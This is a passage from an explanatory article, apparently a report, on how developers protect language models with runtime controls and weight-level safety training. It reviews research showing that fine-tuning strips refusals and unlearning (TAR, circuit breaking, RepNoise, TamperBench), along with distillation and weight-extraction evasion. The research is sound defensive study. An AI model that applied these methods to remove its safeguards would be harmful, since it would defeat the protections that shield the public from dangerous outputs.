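Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but the attribution rests largely on its own request records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The ministry offered no evidence about what Alibaba did. Who is right matters less for runtime controls than for trade policy, because both sides describe distillation as common and useful, and distillation produces a separate model whether or not it is authorised.

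Anthropic's June figures suggest why distillation is hard to stop. Accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send. The individual requests can be harmless, so a filter for dangerous content would let them through. TNW's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that the company can often identify such accounts only after a good deal of distillation has taken place. Traffic was more conspicuous at the peak Anthropic describes in September, when more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 860 each. But Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another.

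Providers can look for patterns across accounts, share what they find, and change their models' answers to make them less useful for training other models. They can also limit who has access. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Limiting access protects the model but also keeps out most legitimate users.

### Models on phones and laptops

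A phone maker that ships a language model gives every buyer a copy of the weights but also supplies the software that runs it. Apple's Foundation Models framework, introduced in 2025, lets apps send requests to a language model of about 3 billion weights that comes with the operating system. According to Apple's documentation, guardrails check both the request and the answer, and the app gets an error instead of text if they find a problem. On Android phones that support it, Google's Gemini Nano runs inside a system service called AICore, which manages the model and its safety features for apps.

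This arrangement works well against an ordinary app. Both operating systems prevent apps from accessing each other's files or the system's own, so an app can use the built-in model only through the system, which applies its checks. This puts the app in much the same position as a customer of a hosted service. But if the phone's owner takes control of the operating system, or obtains the model file and runs it elsewhere, they can skip the checks just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can.

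Encryption makes the weights on a device harder to extract but doesn't make extraction impossible. The device has to decrypt the weights to use them, so at some point both the key and the decrypted weights are on the user's hardware. Secure chips can make them difficult to reach. A server in a locked building also protects the weights by keeping the hardware out of the attacker's hands.

Many app developers have done much less to protect their models. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app markets. Of the apps that contained machine-learning models, 41% did nothing to protect them. The researchers could still recover models from 66% of the apps that did use protection or encryption, using techniques they considered unsophisticated. Most of these were small models for tasks such as recognising faces or reading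 bank cards, and the study came out years before phones had built-in language models, so its figures are weak evidence of how well Apple and Google protect theirs. They do suggest that putting a model inside an app doesn't reliably keep it secret.

Updates and monitoring are weaker on devices as well. A vendor can ship a safer model or a better filter, but it takes effect only once the device installs it, and anyone who has already copied the old file can keep using it. If the vendor keeps requests on the device for privacy, it can't search them for the kind of pattern that exposed the dating apps.

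However, extraction poses less risk for an on-device model than for a large hosted one. Someone who wants a model without runtime controls has little reason to extract a 3-billion-parameter model from a phone when they can download gpt-oss-20b, which has seven times as many parameters. Extraction would matter more if vendors began shipping on-device models that were better than anything available for download.

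### Holding back part of the model

Several proposed designs, including split inference, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption, let users do some of the work on their own hardware but not run the whole model without the developer. Casper and colleagues don't count these three as open-weight release, because users lack a copy they can use independently, and consider them mainly as steps a developer might take before a full release.

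In split inference, the user's device computes some of the network's layers and the developer's server computes the others. Suppose the device has the first layers, $f_1$, and the server has the rest, $f_2$. For a text $x$, the device computes a list of intermediate numbers $h=f_1(x)$ and sends it to the server, which computes the scores for the next token:

$$z=f_2(h)=f_2\big(f_1(x)\big)$$

The developer then keeps much of its control. It can refuse banned accounts and replace or shut down its layers. Since it computes the final scores, it can also adjust the next-token probabilities before returning them. It could also run a probe on $h$, much as Anthropic does with the activations of its hosted models. If the last layers are on the device instead, the user chooses each token and the developer loses some of these options.

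Splitting the calculation between a device and a server slows it down, because each new token requires another exchange between the two. The delay therefore grows with the length of the answer. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, for example, a 500-token answer would involve 25 seconds of waiting on top of the computing time. A fully hosted service sends the question over the network only once. Casper and colleagues regard the overhead as a fundamental limitation. Most of the research they found on split systems had other aims, such as fitting large models onto small devices or hiding users' text from the developer.

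Users may also be able to rebuild the missing layers by training a replacement on the inputs and outputs of the server's part, which they can see. They would then have a complete model and no longer need the server. Casper and colleagues say that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model. Keeping more layers on the server should make this harder, but it also makes the deployment more like an ordinary API and saves the developer less computation. Nobody yet knows how the effort needed to rebuild the layers depends on the size of the model, the share that is hidden, or where the split falls, so developers can't yet say how long a split model's controls would last.

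Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure hardware, which certifies that the model may run there. If that hardware also accepted only an approved serving program, the developer's filters could keep working on a customer's premises. Similar enforcement already exists for ordinary software, but hardware locking needs specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford. Casper and colleagues doubt that the infrastructure would be easy to maintain while models and software change so quickly. They expect hardware locking to help with safety only in niche applications, if at all.

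Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers. With a suitable scheme, anyone can combine the encrypted forms of two numbers $a$ and $b$ into an encrypted form of their sum or product without learning either:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(a)\oplus\mathrm{Enc}(b)\;\to\;\mathrm{Enc}(a+b),\qquad \mathrm{Enc}(a)\otimes\mathrm{Enc}(b)\;\to\;\mathrm{Enc}(a\times b)$$

A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so in principle a user could run a model whose weights are encrypted. In the design that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer publishes the encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt inputs, which it does through an API. Users would have to submit every request to the developer, which could refuse to encrypt dangerous ones. This input check would hold even though the user's hardware did most of the computation.

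The models whose release causes concern are still too large for this method. Existing frameworks can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, according to Casper and colleagues. Compared with the top of that range, gpt-oss-20b has over 200 times as many weights and gpt-oss-120b over 1,000 times as many.

### What runtime controls still do for open-weight models

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which has downloaded the weights and provides its own app or API. The host decides which safety prompt, filters and monitoring to use, and its customers can't skip them, just as OpenAI's customers can't skip OpenAI's. Hosts matter most for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run those themselves.

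How much this helps overall depends on where the harmful requests go. If a share $w$ of them goes to hosts whose services give unsafe answers at rate $a$, and the rest go to bare copies with rate $b$, the combined rate is

$$R=wa+(1-w)b$$

In the earlier worked example, a service gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of harmful requests in the worse case, and a bare model gave them to 30%. If 90% of harmful requests went to such services and the rest to bare copies, the combined rate would be $0.9\times 0.5\%+0.1\times 30\%=3.45\%$. That is far below 30%, so the hosts' filters would prevent many unsafe answers. But bare copies account for 3 of the 3.45 percentage points, so even perfect filters at those services couldn't bring the rate below 3%. Persuading more hosts to adopt a decent filter would achieve more than improving existing filters.

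The formula treats all harmful requests alike, so it overstates how much harm hosts' controls prevent. People who ask for something dangerous out of curiosity or carelessness will mostly use whatever service is convenient. Someone with a serious plan has more reason to run a copy of the model without controls, or to look for a host that filters nothing. The requests that avoid the controls may therefore be less common but more dangerous than those that don't.

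A host can filter with published guard models such as gpt-oss-safeguard instead of training its own. The UK AI Security Institute lists input and output filters, along with tools for checking a model's written reasoning and internal states.

Customers, however, have to rely on the host to tell them what it runs. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. If this is true, those customers unknowingly got another company's model, controls and record-keeping. A host could also drop an expensive filter without its customers noticing.

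The developer's remaining influence is mostly over copies that people haven't made yet. The UK AI Security Institute points out that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and that publishing a safer replacement can make the old one obsolete sooner. A host that cares about safety would presumably switch. Researchers can also partly trace where models go. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring from weights alone which models descend from which. The Institute compares such methods to fingerprinting, which can help investigators even though people can evade it with some effort. Investigators can use these methods to identify a modified copy they find, but not to recover the prompts people have given it.

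Default settings matter a great deal for people who don't try to remove safety controls. A teenager using a companion app, or an office worker using a chatbot that their employer runs on its own server, will get whatever filters the builder included.

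## Experiments on safety training that is stored in the weights

Before releasing a model, a developer can train the effect of a safety prompt or a reranker into the weights. Anyone who has the weights then gets that effect, whatever software they use. The usual method is distillation, in which the developer runs the model with the control in place and then trains the model to give the same answers without it.

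### Distilling a safety prompt

Context distillation trains a model to reproduce a prompt's effect without the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early version from Anthropic. The researchers put a prompt meant to elicit helpful, honest and harmless answers in front of many passages of text, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran a model with 52 billion weights on each prompted passage and stored its 50 most probable next tokens at every position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of several sizes to predict those probabilities from the passage alone.

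Write $s$ for the prompt, $p_0$ for the original model, $p_\theta$ for the model in training and $x_{<t}$ for the passage up to position $t$. The training reduces

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_t D\big(p_0(\cdot\mid s,x_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when the two are identical. If training could bring the loss to zero for every text, the new model would respond to every request without the prompt exactly as the old one did with it, so someone who held the weights could not avoid that behavior by leaving out the prompt.

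This method has a weakness because the model learns from text it did not write. In use it continues its own text, and one odd choice of word can put it in a position unlike anything in its training. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, Microsoft, February 2026) avoids this problem by having the new model write an answer without the prompt. The original model, with the prompt, then computes token probabilities at each position in that answer, and training moves the new model's probabilities towards them. The paper also reverses the divergence to $D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$, which mainly penalises tokens that have high probability under the new model and low probability under the prompted model.

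The experiment used a safety prompt for content moderation, where the model has to decide whether a statement violates safety standards and justify its decision. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on 500 held-out statements.

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Older distillation, no prompt | New distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
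| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The distilled models did better without the prompt than the originals did with it, probably because, unlike the originals, they had also been trained on examples of the task. With 500 statements, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so it is hard to tell which of the two kinds of distillation worked better. A more important limitation is that the experiment tested judging statements, which differs from refusing requests. It is good evidence that training can reproduce the effect of a safety prompt, but much weaker evidence about refusals.

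*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling on harmless data can also erode existing safety training across model families. The format of the training text made a large difference. With one common format, the model's internal states separated harmful from harmless requests less well than before. So a developer that distils a model for a purpose unrelated to safety, such as making it smaller, should retest its safety.

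### Distilling a reranker or a filter

The same idea works for reranking. If a single answer scores at most $y$ with probability $F(y)$, the best of $n$ answers scores at most $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$. A developer can train the model until its single answers follow this second distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, Google DeepMind, July 2024) does this to avoid generating $n$ answers to every request.

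A model that perfectly imitated best-of-$n$ sampling would beat the original model with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 80% for $n=4$. This is because each of $n+1$ independent answers from the original is equally likely to be the best (ignoring ties), so the last one is the best with probability only $1/(n+1)$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (June 2024) reports that training only on the winning answers gave a marginal improvement over the original model. The method therefore also uses the worst answer of each batch in training, so that the model learns what to avoid.

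One round of distillation can at most match best-of-$n$. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes how developers go further by applying best-of-$n$ to the distilled model, distilling the result, and repeating. If each round were perfect, two rounds would turn $F(y)$ into $F(y)^{n^2}$. For $n=4$, this is the same as choosing the best of 16.

The same work describes a related method that trains a model to do well after reranking, assuming the server will keep drawing $n$ answers. This may suit a hosted service, but developers of open-weight models should be wary of it. Someone who has the weights can draw just one answer, and the training did not optimize single answers.

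In the worked example with invented numbers, the bare model gave unsafe answers to 30% of harmful requests. Perfectly distilling the safety prompt would cut the holder's rate to 10%. Perfectly distilling the four-draw reranker as well would cut it to 0.01% if the draws are independent. If the model always fails on the same requests, the rate would stay at 10% because the model would have no safe answers to those requests to learn from, although what it learns from other requests might help. Sessa and colleagues tested their method on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models, so it is uncertain how much of a safety reranker's effect a developer could transfer in practice.

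Even an output filter has a distilled form. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) starts from a model paired with a guard model and trains the main model to imitate the pair. Its authors measure success by the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\max_A\,|p(A)-q(A)|$$

where $A$ is any set of possible answers. If the distance for a request is 0.02, the chance of an unsafe answer differs from that of the guarded system by at most two percentage points. But this method stores what it learns in about 100 vectors that the program puts in front of the user's text, and leaves the weights as they were. That suits a phone maker, which controls the program. For an open-weight release it has the same defect as a written safety prompt, because a holder can leave the vectors out.

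### Refusal training as a wrapper

Distillation into the weights makes a model safer for anyone who runs it as released. But anyone who has the file can also tamper with it by changing the weights or the internal activations. The most common form of tampering is fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly to fit a few more examples, and researchers often measure a safeguard's strength by how many steps it withstands.

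*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which a few fine-tuning steps were enough to remove ordinary refusal training.

A common explanation is that refusal training suppresses a capability without removing it, so further training only has to undo a small change.

Where the change sits in the answer supports this. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) cites a finding that safety training mainly alters the probabilities of the first few tokens. The probability of a whole answer is a product,

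$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\,p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\,p(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

so changing the first factors changes everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model originally opened its reply to some harmful request with a refusal 5% of the time, and that safety training raises this to 99%. Compliant answers fall from 95% to 1%, even if every later factor in the product is the same as before. The model looks transformed, yet very little of it has changed.

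Further training can also largely reverse unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biology part, and an unlearning method called RMU lowered this to 31.2%. After further training to undo the unlearning, the score averaged 64.9% across 26 different attempts.

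The further training might have taught the model the knowledge again, so that result alone doesn't show that the knowledge was there all along. Qi and colleagues have better evidence from a model with a different unlearning safeguard, which regained most of its score even when the further training left out the material that the safeguard had targeted. With an early version of that safeguard, they raised the score from about 25% to over 45% without changing the weights, by laying out the questions differently and reading the model's full answers. The knowledge must therefore have been in the weights already.

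### Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR

If safety training fails because it changes too little, developers could try to change more. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences along these lines.

Circuit breaking works on the model's activations. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations for a text $x$ and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. In outline, the training reduces

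$$\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{harmful}}\big[\max\big(0,\cos(h_\theta(x),h_0(x))\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{harmless}}\big[\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\|\big]$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from the ones that would have led to a harmful answer, and the second keeps the other activations in place. This is meant to disrupt the computation that produces a harmful answer, so that the model can't finish one even after starting it.

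Tamirisa and colleagues tested a published model with this defence. It kept its conversational ability, scoring 8.0 out of 10 against 8.1 for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But after fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded against it 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. This is not very surprising, because the defence was developed against jailbreak prompts, not changes to the weights.

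Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but prepares the model for interference with them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta;\,x,\,h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is high when the model behaves unsafely. For each training example, an algorithm looks for the small disturbance $\delta$ to the activations that increases $L$ the most, and the developer then trains the model to behave safely despite it. Since tampering with weights also alters activations, a model that stays safe under such disturbances might also stay safe after tampering. But the training only covers disturbances up to size $\epsilon$, and someone who changes the weights can cause larger ones.

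TAR, which stands for tampering attack resistance, confronts the problem directly. Tamirisa and colleagues first apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. They then run two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes it, producing tampered weights $a(\theta)$. In the outer loop, the developer measures how unsafe the tampered copy is and adjusts the *original* weights so that the same tampering would achieve less next time. The objective is

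$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the tampered model is dangerous, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the untampered model has lost useful abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance.

Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ affects the outcome of a whole training run would take a great deal of computation. The researchers therefore write $a(\theta)=\theta+\Delta$, treat the attacker's total change $\Delta$ as if it were fixed, and apply to $\theta$ the correction that would make the tampered copy safer.

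The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to matter a lot. An obvious candidate rewards the model for making the attacker's training errors as large as possible. In experiments this disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge the researchers instead rewarded high entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

which is greatest when the model assigns every next token the same probability and so says nothing useful about the subject. With this choice, the defence eventually held along the whole length of the simulated attack.

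The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores after tampering are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. Lower scores are safer, and guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering | General knowledge, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
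| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cyber | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Tampering undid most of RMU's effect and very little of TAR's, though TAR lowered the general knowledge score by about ten percentage points. A version of TAR for refusals did less well. Jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, against 72.5% without the defence, and the conversational score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

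However, an average over attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard can try several methods and keep the best result, so the worst case matters more. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning were more effective against TAR than others.

### TamperBench

Until recently, each defence had its own tests, which made the defences almost impossible to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack, including one with circuit breaking, one with latent adversarial training and one with TAR.

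The researchers tampered with every model in nine ways. In two, they trained the model further on harmless material, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. In six, they deliberately trained it on harmful material, and in one they altered its activations while it was running. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and method, for a total of 7,560 trials. They then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

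They also capped the loss of general ability. A tampered model counted only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. If $S$ is harmfulness, $U$ is general ability, and $m_{a,c}$ is model $m$ after tampering method $a$ with setting $c$, then the worst case is

$$S_{\max}(m)=\max_{a,c}\ S(m_{a,c})\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(m_{a,c})\ge 0.9\,U(m)$$

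Without the cap, the search would select models that comply with every request but have lost much of their knowledge. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, including the defended ones. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six deliberate methods had similar effects, with averages between 0.76 and 0.84 across models. Harmless further training also raised harmfulness, but by less.

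The models' scores before tampering varied. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64, so its score of 0.90 after tampering reflects its weak original safeguards as much as the tampering. Extra safety work by the developer had no consistent effect. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than versions that had only been pretrained (0.76 against 0.84 on average for the 4-billion-weight model). Post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than their pretrained versions, and they gave better answers to harmful requests once they had stopped refusing.

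Among the five hardened models, TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 relative to the undefended original. But even before tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of this 27-point gap to answers in the wrong format and the rest to incorrect answers. A variant of circuit breaking called CRL kept the original's ability and limited the damage from harmless training, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 instead of 0.35. Under deliberate tampering, CRL and the original both averaged 0.85.

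To check whether the published versions of these defences were badly tuned, the researchers applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9% but left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more after deliberate tampering. With four others, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result on the two models that already had safety training. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

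The researchers then tuned two defences against a much weaker form of tampering, which used little training and very little harmful material. Harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B with a method called Booster, and from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR. When the researchers returned to full-strength tampering, every tuned model had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. So defences of this kind may protect against carelessness or somebody who gives up early, but do almost nothing against someone who persists.

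In these tests, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. With 30 settings and one method of tampering, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller version. With a second method, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and the smaller version reached 0.89. Three comparisons are too few to establish a trend, and the most capable open-weight models are larger than the ones compared here.

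Some of the measurements are rough. Hossain and colleagues estimated general ability from 560 questions, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points for a model that scores 45%. The 10% cap allows such a model to lose 4.5 points, so some models that lost more than the cap allows will have passed by chance. The harmfulness score also rewards convincing answers, which may be wrong. These problems could shift individual figures but could hardly explain the same outcome in all 21 models. The tests covered only models that refuse, leaving out those whose developers had filtered dangerous material from the training data.

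### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reviewed independent tests of such defences and put the best confirmed resistance at several hundred steps. They add that defences that last longer than usual tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

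The two sets of findings don't strictly contradict each other. Let $T_a$ be the number of steps that attack $a$ needs to defeat a safeguard. Its real resistance is the smallest value over all possible attacks:

$$R=\min_a T_a$$

A paper can test only some of the possible attacks, and the minimum over those can't be smaller than the minimum over all of them. Every published figure is therefore an upper limit on $R$, and new attacks can lower that limit but never raise it. The defence's developers usually stop looking for new attacks before other people do.

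Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations for harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had found that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their program always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same model and program, shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most harmful of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

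TAR had the same problem. The original paper reported that of three particular attacks, two failed completely and one partly succeeded, reaching about 45% on the biology test. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%. The original figures were within the range they observed, so there is no reason to suspect the developers of misreporting. Results varied widely between runs, and the developers had measured only one. If an attack works with probability $p$ each time, at least one of $k$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. An attack that works 30% of the time will usually fail when tested once, but it has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts.

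Small changes to the training procedure had a similar effect. Replacing the developers' training program with a standard one made the attacks succeed more reliably, even with the same settings. Qi and colleagues trace this to how TAR worked. When it resisted an attack, it seems to have made the first few updates so large that they wrecked the model, and its protection depended on the attacker's training failing in that way.

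The tests of usefulness also had gaps. Tamirisa and colleagues measured general knowledge, where the loss was about ten points. Qi and colleagues tried more kinds of task on the updated TAR model and found that it could barely do school mathematics, scoring 4.8% compared with 74.4% for the original. Its programming score fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced gibberish in response to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology than before (18.8% instead of 4.3% on one set), probably because the new training had partly overwritten the old refusals.

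The claims have since become more modest. Qi and colleagues quote the TAR paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps, while a version of the paper that cites their retest claims resistance to hundreds. Qi and colleagues want developers to state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand. They compare this to the way safes are rated. One rating from Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard with a similar rating could be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone.

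The outside testers are not entirely independent of one another. Casper also co-wrote TamperBench, and Peter Henderson contributed to both the review and the retests. But Qi and colleagues mostly reran other people's published models and programs, and Hossain and colleagues have released their own tools, so a sceptic can repeat the work. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says that current defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee a released model's safety.

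The number of training steps is also a poor measure of effort. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates about \$200 for 10,000 steps on a small model. A step on a model with 100 times as many weights needs roughly 100 times the computation, so the same number of steps would cost about \$20,000. It is unknown whether a larger model would need the same number of steps, and when the post was written its author knew of no rigorous study of the question. A cost of \$20,000 would deter a hobbyist more than a criminal organisation. Finding suitable training material might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation, but Casper and colleagues consider that uncertain.

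*TamperTest* improves measurement by tracking a model's safety and ability throughout the tampering, instead of only before and after, and condenses the result into one number for comparing models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests should cover more than further training, because people who run a model themselves can also interfere with its safeguards without changing the weights. Since a defence is judged by the minimum described above, broader tests can lower the estimates of what current defences withstand but not raise them.

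### Defences that act during or after fine-tuning

Developers apply all the defences described so far before release. Hossain and colleagues distinguish these from defences applied during fine-tuning and defences that repair the model afterwards. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model through an API can use both of the later kinds. During fine-tuning, it can mix safety examples into each customer's training data or add a penalty that discourages changes to the model's refusals. After training, it can adjust the weights again to restore lost safeguards before the customer uses the model.

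These methods are steps in the program that trains the model, so they work only if a central party controls the fine-tuning. When the weights are public, anyone who holds them can run that program without those steps, just as they can leave an output filter out of the program that serves the model. The developer never sees the modified copy, so it cannot repair the model.

People who fine-tune a released model and want it to stay safe can still use such defences themselves. For example, a hospital that trains an open-weight model on its own documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, so it would be sensible to mix safety examples into the training data or test the resulting model.

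## Experiments on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Instead of training a model to refuse, a developer can try to keep it from learning the dangerous subject. Someone who wants the capability then has no refusal to remove and must teach the subject to the model. Several groups have measured how much more text and computation this takes than recovering knowledge already in the weights, mostly using small models and harmless stand-ins for the dangerous subjects.

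### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to limit the models' knowledge of biological threats without reducing their other knowledge. They trained a baseline model on unfiltered text and the others on what remained of the same collection after filtering, repeating a little of it so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

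The filter has two stages. The first is a keyword search, which takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of documents. The researchers had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, went straight into the training data. The second stage is a small classifier that reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to be unsafe. For example, the classifier should let through a notice telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, even though it contains a suspicious word. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

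In the main experiment, the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on more selective text. Their weak filter used the classifier in the final phase only and dropped 4.96% of the documents there. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier caught 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous.

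To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues started from the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test on which Tamirisa and colleagues had tried TAR. It has a flaw: always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, although guessing at random would score 25%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps 868 questions and leaves out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, never shows the model the options together. For each possible answer $a$ to a question $x$, the researchers compute how probable the model finds it, corrected for length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice:

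$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\ \frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid x)$$

The researchers trained the baseline until it scored above 50% on the public test. On the version without visible options, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On the multiple-choice version, they also scored below the baseline, though models with circuit breaking, the defence that disrupts activations for harmful text, scored lower still. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no loss outside biology.

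The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related text. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times what they found for defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it soon disabled circuit breaking. The filtered models did less well in one comparison, in which the researchers altered the activations and used multiple-choice questions. Altering the activations failed when the questions came without answer options, so it may have improved the models' guessing more than their knowledge.

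The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting that a model that had learned falsehoods would be harder to teach. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and the filtered models' scores often went up.

These results are much better than those for TAR or circuit breaking, but they come from the method's developers. Outside testers later found attacks on TAR and RepNoise that their developers had missed, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that other forms of tampering could extract more dangerous knowledge from their models. They have published the models, so others can try. The models are also weaker than other open models of their size and have no chat training. A test of biology facts is weak evidence of whether a model could guide somebody through laboratory work.

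### Information supplied at the time of use

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper and meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the baseline answered well.

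Filtering changes the weights to make $p(y\mid x)$ small, where $y$ is a correct dangerous answer and $x$ is the request alone. Someone who runs the model can put a document $d$ before the request, or let a search engine find one, and sample the answer from $p(y\mid d,x)$ instead. A safety prompt also adds text to the model's input, but its purpose is to make dangerous answers less likely.

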